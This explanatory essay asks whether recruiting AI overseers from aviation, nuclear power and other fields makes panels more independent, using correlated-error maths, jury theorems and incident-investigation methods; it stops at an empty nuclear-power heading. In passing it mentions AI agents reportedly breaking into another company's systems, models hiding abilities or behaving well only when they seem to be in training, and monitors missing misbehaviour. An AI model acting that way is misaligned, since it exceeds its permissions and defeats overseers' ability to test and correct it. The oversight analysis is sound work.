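# Recruiting AI overseers from outside machine learning: does it make their judgments more independent?

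## What is being proposed, and where do AI overseers come from now?

Overseeing advanced AI means testing AI systems, examining the companies that build them, and deciding, or advising on, whether a system is safe enough to train further, use or release. It has been a paid occupation for only a few years. "Overseer" here means a person who does this work for a government body, an evaluator, an auditor or a board.

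Some governments run institutes to oversee AI. Britain launched what is now the AI Security Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and it tests models before their release and advises ministers. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Other evaluators are independent of both government and the companies. One of them, the nonprofit METR, measures what "frontier" models (the most capable of their day) can do and reviews developers' own reports on risk. Auditors check a company against a written standard, and from 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire one every year. Some companies also have a safety committee on their board. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair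 its committee.

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically give a system questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses. Some of these tests measure dangerous skills, such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying, and a few examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model.

Much of the technical staff in these bodies comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following written rules. The proposed remedy is to recruit some overseers from aviation, nuclear power, biosecurity, cybersecurity, economics and social science, fields with a longer record of managing danger or studying people. Here, an insider is an overseer whose training and career were in machine learning, and an outsider is one whose training and career were in another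 field. Few people would dispute that outsiders know useful things, but it is much less clear whether they reach their own judgments once they work alongside insiders.

### Shared errors and borrowed judgments

People who learnt the same methods from the same literature tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose four overseers read a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument relies on an automated monitor that caught 99 out of 100 staged attempts at misbehaviour. All four overseers have built such monitors, so they check how the developer staged the attempts, find the work sound, and approve. None of them asks who reads the monitor's alerts at night, or whether that person has seen so many false alarms that they now dismiss alerts without checking. All four may be excellent at the job, but they made the same mistake, and a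 fifth overseer with the same background would probably have made it too.

Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges make in the same direction on the same cases. They matter because a panel corrects its members only where their mistakes differ. A judge who errs on different cases from the current members can improve the panel even if she is somewhat less accurate than they are. How much less accurate she can be depends on how strongly everyone's errors are correlated.

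Evaluators' training is only one source of such errors. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only in its final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught incidents like the one of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Every evaluator who tested only finished models had that blind spot, regardless of academic background. Apollo, itself an AI evaluator, notes that several people and organisations had already called final-version testing insufficient. A shared blind spot therefore does not prove that shared training caused it, and insiders do sometimes recognise the limits of their own methods.

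Agreement between overseers is harder to interpret than error, because two signatures on the same conclusion don't show how each overseer reached it. If each worked through the evidence alone, the second signature is a reason for more confidence, though a weaker one if they share the same training. If the second overseer signed because the first knows more about neural networks, the document reflects only one person's judgment. This is deference, which means adopting another person's judgment because you think they know more. Deference is often sensible for the individual. A nuclear engineer with no view on whether a training method works does well to adopt the view of someone who has one. But the panel then doesn't get the separate judgment it hired her to provide.

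Socialisation, in which a recruit gradually adopts the assumptions of the institution they join, is slower and harder to notice. After two years among colleagues who treat certain questions as settled, a recruit may stop asking those questions, and will then reach the same conclusions as the colleagues without consulting anybody.

### Two predictions about outsiders

One prediction is that outsiders make different errors, so a mixed panel would catch what a panel of insiders would miss. The best-known case for it comes from Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, they called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate to the critical questions and argued that only a "sociotechnical"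 approach could limit the dangers. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that this means placing the risks of an AI system within the larger social and technical systems it belongs to. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that in his opening remarks at a workshop for safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability, he asked for deep technical work joined to an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

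A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute makes the argument by comparison with cars. Expert engineers alone cannot design a safe car, because someone has to know how much force different human bodies can take, what tires or distracts a driver, the limits of human eyesight, and how drivers behave towards one another. Without that help, engineers would predictably make the same mistakes about drivers, even if they got the engine right. Data & Society (2024), a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, also drew on safety engineering in a policy brief that covers government hiring for AI. The brief argues that safety engineering has long treated safety as a property of people and institutions as well as machines, and that governments should hire accordingly, including from outside the sciences. *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), a paper subtitled "Why AI Safety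 Demands Diverse Teams", makes the boldest proposal. It would treat alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, as a social science problem, on the ground that social scientists already have models for understanding and aligning motives.

These writers claim that insiders leave certain questions unasked, but none of them measured anyone's errors. The claim is serious because when nobody asks a question, everyone misses the answer, and their errors are as strongly correlated as errors can be. To improve oversight, though, a recruit from another field would have to ask the question once she is on the panel and be right about the answer often enough to be worth hearing.

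The rival prediction is that outsiders lack the knowledge to contest insiders, so recruiting them adds overseers without adding independent judgments. The strongest support for this view comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a report on how the United States might safely run a single government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with binding legal authority over the programme. The technical teams would have to present a safety case before training a model, after the main phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to further systems. Each time, the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board voted for it.

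Hastings-Woodhouse wants such a board to consist of technical experts who can find flaws in a safety case. Her model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an American agency whose members must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety. She admits that the model does not transfer neatly, because nobody has settled what counts as expertise in the large-scale risks of AI. In informal polling at NeurIPS, the main annual machine-learning conference, many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence". In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. She concludes that a project should be wary of treating a general record of machine-learning publications as a qualification, and should judge candidates on their specific understanding of loss of control over AI systems and the worst misuses of those systems.

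If people who have spent their careers in machine learning lack these concepts, an airline safety manager presumably has even more to learn. The prediction that outsiders will defer rests on this inference, which has some force. But the evidence also counts against many insiders, and Hastings-Woodhouse does not limit suitable candidates to people trained in machine learning. She includes people who test and validate military systems, many of whom would be outsiders by training. She holds that contesting a safety case takes special knowledge, but not that people from other fields cannot have or acquire it.

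In that survey, greater familiarity with the concepts strongly predicted seeing more risk, which is a problem for her own remedy. People may become worried as they learn more, or worried people may be more likely to read up, and the correlation can't show which. Either way, choosing a board for familiarity would to some extent mean choosing it for its conclusions, and its members would lean the same way on the same cases. She also cites surveys in which machine-learning researchers at large gave lower estimates of the risk than safety specialists did, and in which researchers at the leading laboratories expected AGI much sooner than academics did. A panel could therefore gain some variety by drawing on different groups of insiders.

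The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* adds a practical reason to expect deference. Its researchers interviewed officials and specialists about who could respond to an AI emergency in the United States, and were told that people with world-class expertise in both AI and another relevant field are exceedingly rare. Such people matter because they can translate between specialists. A biologist and a machine-learning engineer who have never worked together typically need much longer than a crisis lasts to develop a common technical language. Without a translator, the biologist may have exactly the knowledge the panel lacks but be unable to convey it.

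How much machine learning an overseer needs to know depends largely on how far the judgment concerns the model's inner workings. Most outsiders would have to take somebody's word on whether a system has learnt to behave well only when its inputs suggest that it is in training. But Apollo Research argues that many risks come as much from how a company runs a model as from the model itself. Its examples are whether the company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model, and how the company responds to alarming behaviour. An inspector from another industry could look into those matters with fairly little knowledge of machine learning.

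The case for deferring to specialists also weakens if their methods for testing AI are unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results hold outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Outsiders, however, may learn how unreliable these methods are later than specialists do.

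### Who does the work now

Britain's AI Security Institute is the larger of the two government bodies and has published more about its people. Its recruitment notice, *Careers*, tells applicants that many of its staff came from leading industrial and academic laboratories and that substantial experience of machine learning, especially with large language models, helps in most technical roles. But it also says that some of the institute's most valuable hires will have expertise in another domain, and it names cybersecurity. The usual selection process for technical posts includes a technical interview and a take-home coding test, though the institute adapts it to the candidate. A coding test is reasonable for engineers, but it would exclude many people who understand how aircraft accidents happen.

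In 2023 the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, appointed a seven-member advisory board, whose names BusinessCloud published. Two members came from machine learning: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center. Three came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the coming AI summit. Most of the board therefore came from outside machine learning, but the research staff came from within it. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced that he had hired a team of AI researchers in eleven weeks, and Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine-learning academic, directed them. An external member, meaning someone an institution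 appoints from outside its own staff, can still be an insider by profession, as Bengio and Christiano were.

The AI Security Institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, when the government advertised for a new director in the institute's *Director AISI* in June 2026. Two equal leaders run the institute. A Chief Research Officer is in charge of the science, and the Director is in charge of policy, national security and operations. The advertisement asked for a strong understanding of AI systems or a proven ability to acquire technical expertise quickly, so someone from another field could qualify. In August, the post went to Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had long advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He replaced Adam Beaumont, an interim director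 who went back to GCHQ. The new chief strategy officer is a career official, but according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he previously led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams.

Not everyone on the scientific side fits neatly into either category. Before the August changes, the AI Security Institute listed among its senior scientists Chris Summerfield, an Oxford cognitive neuroscientist who has also worked at Google DeepMind. Job titles alone are not enough to tell whether someone like him is the kind of translator the Institute for Law & AI's interviewees found so scarce, or has spent long enough among machine-learning researchers to share their assumptions.

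The American institute began with a similar division of labour. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* records that Raimondo named five additions to the leadership of what was then the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Axios described their careers. Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety, with the task of designing and conducting the tests. The other four were Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, as senior adviser; Adam Russell, from the University of Southern California, as chief vision officer; an official who had managed large Commerce Department projects; and a White House staff member who took over international engagement. The person from inside the AI field was therefore in charge of testing, while colleagues from other backgrounds held posts in which they would mainly see the results.

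This arrangement matters for both predictions. Outsiders who advise, direct or set strategy have to rely on insiders' test results in a way that outsiders who design the tests do not. If outsiders in such posts turn out to agree with insiders, the reason may be their role rather than a lack of ability. There are exceptions in more junior posts. After the federal hiring freeze of July 2025, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that CAISI had slightly over 20 staff, including cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists who worked alongside machine learning specialists.

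Collin Burns lost the directorship of CAISI in the spring of 2026 after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, succeeded him in April and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over temporarily. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* notes that Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he entered government. The Commerce Department gave no date for a permanent appointment. These changes show how outsiders can be appointed without anyone having decided that they judge better. Sufficiently senior machine-learning specialists have often worked for the companies they would examine,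 and many hold shares in them, so conflict-of-interest rules push the choice towards people from elsewhere.

All this describes a few dozen named people. So far as is known, neither institute has published a count of its staff by profession. The British figures cover only the total and the technical share, and "technical" includes virologists as well as machine-learning engineers. For the American side, the Institute for Law & AI says that precise figures are unavailable and that only the government could assess its own gaps. Any exact figure for the proportion of insiders is therefore a guess.

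### Why demand is rising in 2026

Legislation is one of two developments that have made the supply of overseers an urgent question. In July 2026 Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, which the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls the first American law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. California and New York have similar laws that do not require audits. The Illinois requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must pay an independent third party to audit it every year. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks only compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and limit catastrophic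 risk. Auditors in other industries routinely check whether companies have kept their own written commitments.

Still, the law requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Latham & Watkins expects this to sharply reduce the number of eligible auditors at first, because financial auditors and compliance consultants may lack the AI expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the institutional independence that the law demands. The firm advises developers to consider companies that already audit cybersecurity or algorithms and could acquire the missing knowledge by 2028. Illinois may thus draw outsiders into AI oversight because there are too few insiders. The law allows mixed teams, since an audit firm needs access to specialists but need not consist of them.

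The laboratories have also promised to work with outside evaluators. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to host "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access to the company comparable to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz considers them good choices but argues that the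 terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

METR is on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, and then took on Anthropic's own incidents. METR may well be in demand because its work is the best available. But if its staff have a blind spot, it now affects the assessment of two leading developers, and hiring a second evaluator with a similar background would do less to correct it than the longer list of names suggests. All four of OpenAI's assessors are AI research organisations. Anthropic's list is more mixed because it includes a biosecurity group and a consultancy, Accenture, although Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads its part of the work.

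In these arrangements, "independent" means free of financial ties to the developer. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and lists expertise in frontier models as a separate requirement. Illinois forbids an auditor and a developer to have a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories. That standard is awkward for Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership from December 2025. These rules are a sensible guard against financial bias, but they don't prevent an honest auditor from making the same mistakes as the developer's own engineers.

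The Illinois law may produce some data on where AI auditors come from. Like the General Assembly's text of May 2026, the enacted law requires the auditor to list everyone who took part in the audit. Developers must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety. If the names are not redacted, anyone will be able to look up where the auditors trained, and a public count of AI overseers by profession could begin in 2028.

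## How much does a judge with different errors add to a panel?

Suppose nine overseers each estimate how many hours a developer would take to notice and shut down an AI system that had begun to misbehave, and the panel reports the average. Assume for now that the overseers are equally accurate and that none tends to estimate too high or too low. We can then measure each overseer's accuracy by the variance of their errors, which is the average of the squared errors. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. Suppose it is 10 hours for every overseer.

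The other number that matters is r, the correlation between two overseers' errors. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always make the same error. An r of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the variance in each overseer's errors comes from a source they all share, such as the literature they learnt from, and the other 40% is particular to that overseer.

### The formula

Write σ² for the variance of one judge's errors. The error of the average is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of that sum divided by n². The variance of the sum consists of σ² for each of the n judges, plus rσ² for each pairing of one judge with another. Counted in both directions, there are n(n − 1) such pairings. Adding everything up and dividing by n² gives:

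variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the judges are independent, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the panel's:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Nine insiders with r = 0.6 are therefore equivalent to about 1.55 independent judges (9/5.8). Their average has a typical error of 8.0 hours, compared with 10 for any one of them. Averaging nine independent judges would reduce it to 3.3 hours.

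Adding more insiders hardly helps. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives 1 / [r + (1 − r)/n]. As n grows, (1 − r)/n approaches zero, so the effective number can never exceed 1/r. When r is 0.6, that limit is 1.67, and a hundred insiders would have an effective number of 1.66. Adding insiders averages out their individual errors but doesn't reduce the error they share.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general problem, focusing on normally distributed errors. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. In the example, a tenth insider raises the effective number from 1.55 to 1.56, while an equally accurate tenth overseer whose errors correlate at only 0.2 with everyone else's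 raises it to 1.76.

The value of 0.6 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for AI overseers, but it isn't implausible for professionals with a common training. Slides on the National Academies website cite a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on 28,000 forecasts by professional economists, in which the mean forecast was only 21% better than the average forecaster. A large, unbiased panel has a typical error √r times that of one member. If "better" refers to typical error, the economists' r was about 0.6, and if it refers to squared error, r was nearer 0.8. This inference is crude because the forecasters may also have shared a bias.

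### Replacing three of the insiders

Suppose three of the nine insiders are replaced by equally accurate outsiders, whose errors correlate at 0.2 with those of every other judge on the panel. With σ² set to 1, the nine variances contribute 9. The 30 ordered pairings of insiders contribute 0.6 each, or 18, and the other 42 pairings contribute 0.2 each, or 8.4. Dividing the total of 35.4 by 81 gives a variance of 0.437, so the panel is worth about 2.29 independent judges.

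That figure assumes that the outsiders report what they think. Suppose each one first hears the six insiders' average, then reports the midpoint between that average and her own estimate. The insiders' estimates then make up five sixths of the weight in the panel's average instead of two thirds, and the effective number drops to 1.88. If the outsiders simply copy the insiders' average, it drops to 1.5. This is slightly worse than the original panel, because only the six insiders now contribute estimates of their own.

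| Panel | Typical error of the average (hours) | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine insiders | 8.0 | 1.55 |
| Six insiders, three outsiders who report their own estimates | 6.6 | 2.29 |
| Six insiders, three outsiders who go halfway to the insiders' average | 7.3 | 1.88 |
| Six insiders, three outsiders who copy the insiders' average | 8.2 | 1.50 |

Deference is hard to discourage because it makes the person who defers more accurate. An outsider working alone has a typical error of 10 hours. If she moves her estimate halfway to the insiders' average, her error falls to about 7.2 hours, but the panel's rises from 6.6 to 7.3. An institution that scored its members one by one would therefore reward deference, even though the panel loses about half of what it gained from recruiting outsiders. The record of Australia's central bank board is relevant to how often lay members of real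 committees defer in this way.

Outsiders may also be worse at the job. If their errors correlate at 0.2 with every other judge's, the mixed panel outperforms nine insiders until the outsiders' error variance is about 3.5 times the insiders', which means a typical error of nearly 19 hours instead of 10. That seems a generous allowance for someone new to AI, but it depends heavily on the assumed correlation. If the outsiders correlate with everyone at 0.4, the mixed panel is worth only 1.85 independent judges even when they are as accurate as the insiders, and nine insiders do better once the outsiders' error variance exceeds about 1.7 times the insiders'. The correlation among the three outsiders matters much less. If they all came from the same field and correlated at 0.6 with one another, but still at 0.2 with the insiders, the panel would be worth 2.14 independent judges. To apply any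 of this to a real panel, someone would have to estimate r from judgments on cases whose outcomes later became known.

### Bias, weights and votes

The correlation r does not measure a bias that all the judges share, because it describes how errors vary from case to case. Suppose everyone on the panel assumes that somebody reads the monitor's alerts promptly, and so underestimates the shutdown time by 5 hours on average. The average of nine insiders then has a typical error of about 9.5 hours, and no number of extra insiders could bring it below 5. Three outsiders without this bias would bring it down to 7.4. If they shared the bias, the error would still fall to 8.3, but the 5-hour bias would remain.

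A chair who knew all the correlations would give the three outsiders a combined 64% of the weight, which would raise the panel's effective number from 2.29 under equal weights to 2.70. But no chair knows them, and *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* shows that the combined estimate is quite sensitive to how strongly the sources depend on one another, so equal weighting is reasonable. A chair who gives extra weight to the people who know the most machine learning does the same damage as outsiders who defer.

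Many panels vote instead of averaging. The classic result on voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If an odd number of jurors decide independently, and each is right with the same probability, greater than one half, then a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one juror. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Nine independent overseers who are each right 70% of the time would have a correct majority 90% of the time. In 1992 Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes, showing that the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the jury grows if the votes are, on average, only weakly correlated.

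Insiders may not meet that condition. Suppose that in 60% of cases the insiders all follow a common source that is right 70% of the time, and that in the rest they vote independently, each with the same 70% accuracy. Any two insiders' votes then have a correlation of 0.6, and a majority of nine is right 78% of the time. If three of them are replaced with independent, equally competent outsiders, the majority is still right 78% of the time. When the six remaining insiders vote as a bloc, they outvote the three outsiders, and when they don't, all nine votes would have been independent without the outsiders. So the recruits who improved the average make no difference to the majority's accuracy unless they can change an insider's mind.

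The voting rule therefore matters as much as who is on the panel. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would need a supermajority to let an AGI project continue. Three outsiders could block an approval on their own if that meant seven votes out of nine, but not if it meant six. The seven-vote threshold would also let them block a system that was safe.

Juries with the same correlation coefficient can perform differently, because different voting patterns can produce the same coefficient. Kaniovski (2008) identified a family of such patterns in which correlation has no effect on a jury's competence. He also found that adding members to a positively correlated jury can make it worse up to a certain size, beyond which more members help. *Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2008) allows for correlated votes and jurors of unequal competence, and states the further assumption that jurors vote according to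 their own information and not strategically. An outsider who defers to the specialists' expertise violates this assumption.

### Separate origins, shared mistakes

The outsiders' lower correlation has so far been an assumption. Experiments can test whether people who work separately make separate mistakes, and the best-known one comes from software engineering. In "N-version programming", several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system acts on the majority's output. The method helps only if programs written separately also fail separately. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

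Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million randomly generated cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if the failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

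In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the joint failures did not come from one university's students having all learnt the same things. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

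Another explanation they offer is that testing may catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer more easily than mistakes many people make, so a disproportionate share of the surviving faults are common ones. If review works the same way on safety cases, that is a problem for panels, because colleagues will catch most of an overseer's individual mistakes and the mistakes left will be ones they would all have made.

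The analogy with overseers is imperfect because the programmers included no real outsiders. Their earlier degrees ranged from mathematics to biology and management science, but all of them had taken university courses in mathematics and computer science. The experiment is strong evidence that working separately is not enough to produce independent errors, and much weaker evidence that different training would also fail. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and said that N-version programming could still work if designers allowed for joint failures. Some of the method's proponents attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that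 at very high levels of reliability no experiment could justify assuming independence. Panels of AI overseers pose a similar problem, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to observe whether a panel tends to miss them together. In software, people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again now that language models have made each one cheap to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

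### Can diversity beat ability?

Some oversight is a search for flaws, which averaging describes poorly. When people read a safety case, one reader who finds a serious flaw may be enough. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled group work as a search of this kind. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and must choose between the 20 who scored highest after the top scorer and 20 picked at random. They argue that the random 20 do better under certain conditions.

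Hong and Page's evidence is partly a simulation. The possible solutions are 2,000 positions on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An "agent" is a rule for searching the circle, made up of three step sizes. It moves whenever one of its steps reaches a better position. When none does, it stops and the next agent continues from there. When the steps could be up to 12 positions long, the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.6 as a group, and ten random agents reached 94.5. The best agents tended to have similar step sizes and so got stuck in the same places. In groups of twenty, the random agents' lead in average value shrank from about two to about one.

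Ability varied little in this contest. In the one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Picking agents at random therefore sacrificed almost no ability, and the worked example above similarly assumed that outsiders were equally accurate. An organisation choosing between a machine-learning specialist and someone who has never trained a model faces a wider gap in ability.

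Hong and Page also stated a theorem that a large enough random group of agents outperforms an equally large group of the best performers. It assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent can always find the best solution alone, that wherever one agent gets stuck some other agent can make progress, and that there is a single best agent. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, gives a counterexample and shows that the theorem must also assume that no two solutions have equal value. Thompson argues that the corrected theorem is trivial. The proof draws agents from a pool with replacement, so the pool must contain unlimited copies of each. When the groups are large enough, the "best" group consists entirely of copies of one agent, which achieve no more together than it does alone. The random group contains at least one copy of every agent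 and, by assumption, always finds the solution. The result is therefore unsurprising, and its "best" group is unlike any that a real employer would hire.

Thompson also reran the simulation. The groups she chose to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the experiment illustrated the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

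*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* defends the theorem, calling Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, though it finds considerable value in her point about randomness. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sided with Thompson and constructed a similar theorem, without the clones, in which ability outweighs diversity. He still accepted that diversity is one important factor among others. The most useful finding for anyone hiring overseers may come from *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports a replication of the simulations. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

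Evidence suggests that how much a judge with different errors adds depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated quantities, while ability tended to matter more when they solved difficult technical or mathematical problems. Overseers estimate quantities, such as how long a company would take to react to an alarm, but they also face tasks much closer to technical problem-solving, such as working out whether a model has learnt to hide its abilities during tests.

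Hong and Page's model assumes that all agents value every solution identically, so as soon as one finds an improvement, the whole group recognises and adopts it. The debate over clones has paid too little attention to this assumption. But an airline safety manager who finds a gap in a developer's safety case still has to persuade the insiders on her panel that it is a gap.

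## What could specialists from aviation, nuclear power, biosecurity, cybersecurity, economics and social science add?

An outsider will persuade a panel more easily if she can show how she found a gap. All six fields have methods that others can learn and repeat, so an insider who doubts her conclusion can check the steps that led to it.

A specialist may fill a gap in the panel's knowledge. For example, someone who has worked night shifts might ask who reads the monitor's alerts. Or she may judge differently on a question the insiders have already considered, as when two overseers read the same test results and only one would approve the release. In the shutdown example, filling a gap would remove the 5-hour bias that everyone shared, while a different judgment would lower the correlation between errors. A panel can often fill a gap by reading a report or hiring a consultant for a week.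 To get a different judgment, it needs the specialist as a member, and she has to keep her own view after she joins.

### Aviation

When an airliner crashes, the investigators work for neither the airline nor its regulator. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Investigators use the wreckage and recordings to reconstruct the sequence of events, then ask why each action that contributed to the crash made sense to the person who took it. This draws on human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they work with machines. The investigators publish their findings and recommend changes to aircraft, procedures or training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems already in use, operators tend to suppress incident reports, or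 regulators to politicise them, where operator, regulator and investigator are not separate.

Crashes are rare, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and crew members send voluntary, confidential reports. According to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), each record contains coded entries for the weather, the aircraft components, the people involved and other conditions, plus a narrative in ordinary language. An analyst can therefore look for combinations of causes, such as icing with poor visibility. *Beyond Training* endorses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve incident reporting under the European Union's AI Act in the same way, by separating reports from liability and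 setting up independent investigation authorities.

These methods would change how an overseer judges whether a company has fixed the cause of an incident. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, deletes a customer's records. The company retrains the model, shows in tests that it no longer deletes records, and asks to resume using the agent. An accident investigator would want to know why the agent had permission to delete records, what the employee supervising it could see, and how many harmless warnings that employee had already clicked through. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach, tracing incidents to the system's design, the context and the cognitive demands of the task. It also lists the records investigators would need, including the agent's activity logs and information about its tools. An overseer who followed this approach might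 well refuse the company's request even if the retraining had worked.

AI researchers already use some of these methods. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites work by Mylius, who used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of failures produce an accident. It also cites a framework for agent incidents that borrows from human factors, but concludes that incident analysis "remains nascent" in AI safety.

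Aviation's methods work poorly for AI failures that go unnoticed. A plane crash is obvious, but a person who acts on a chatbot's false answer may never learn that it was false. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents of AI harm in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell regard such figures as severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent and the law requires reports only of very serious events. Even with an accurate count, calculating an incident rate would require a measure of AI use, comparable to the number of flights in aviation. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few dozen people may work on a particular model's safeguards, so their managers could guess who had written a report.

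### Nuclear power

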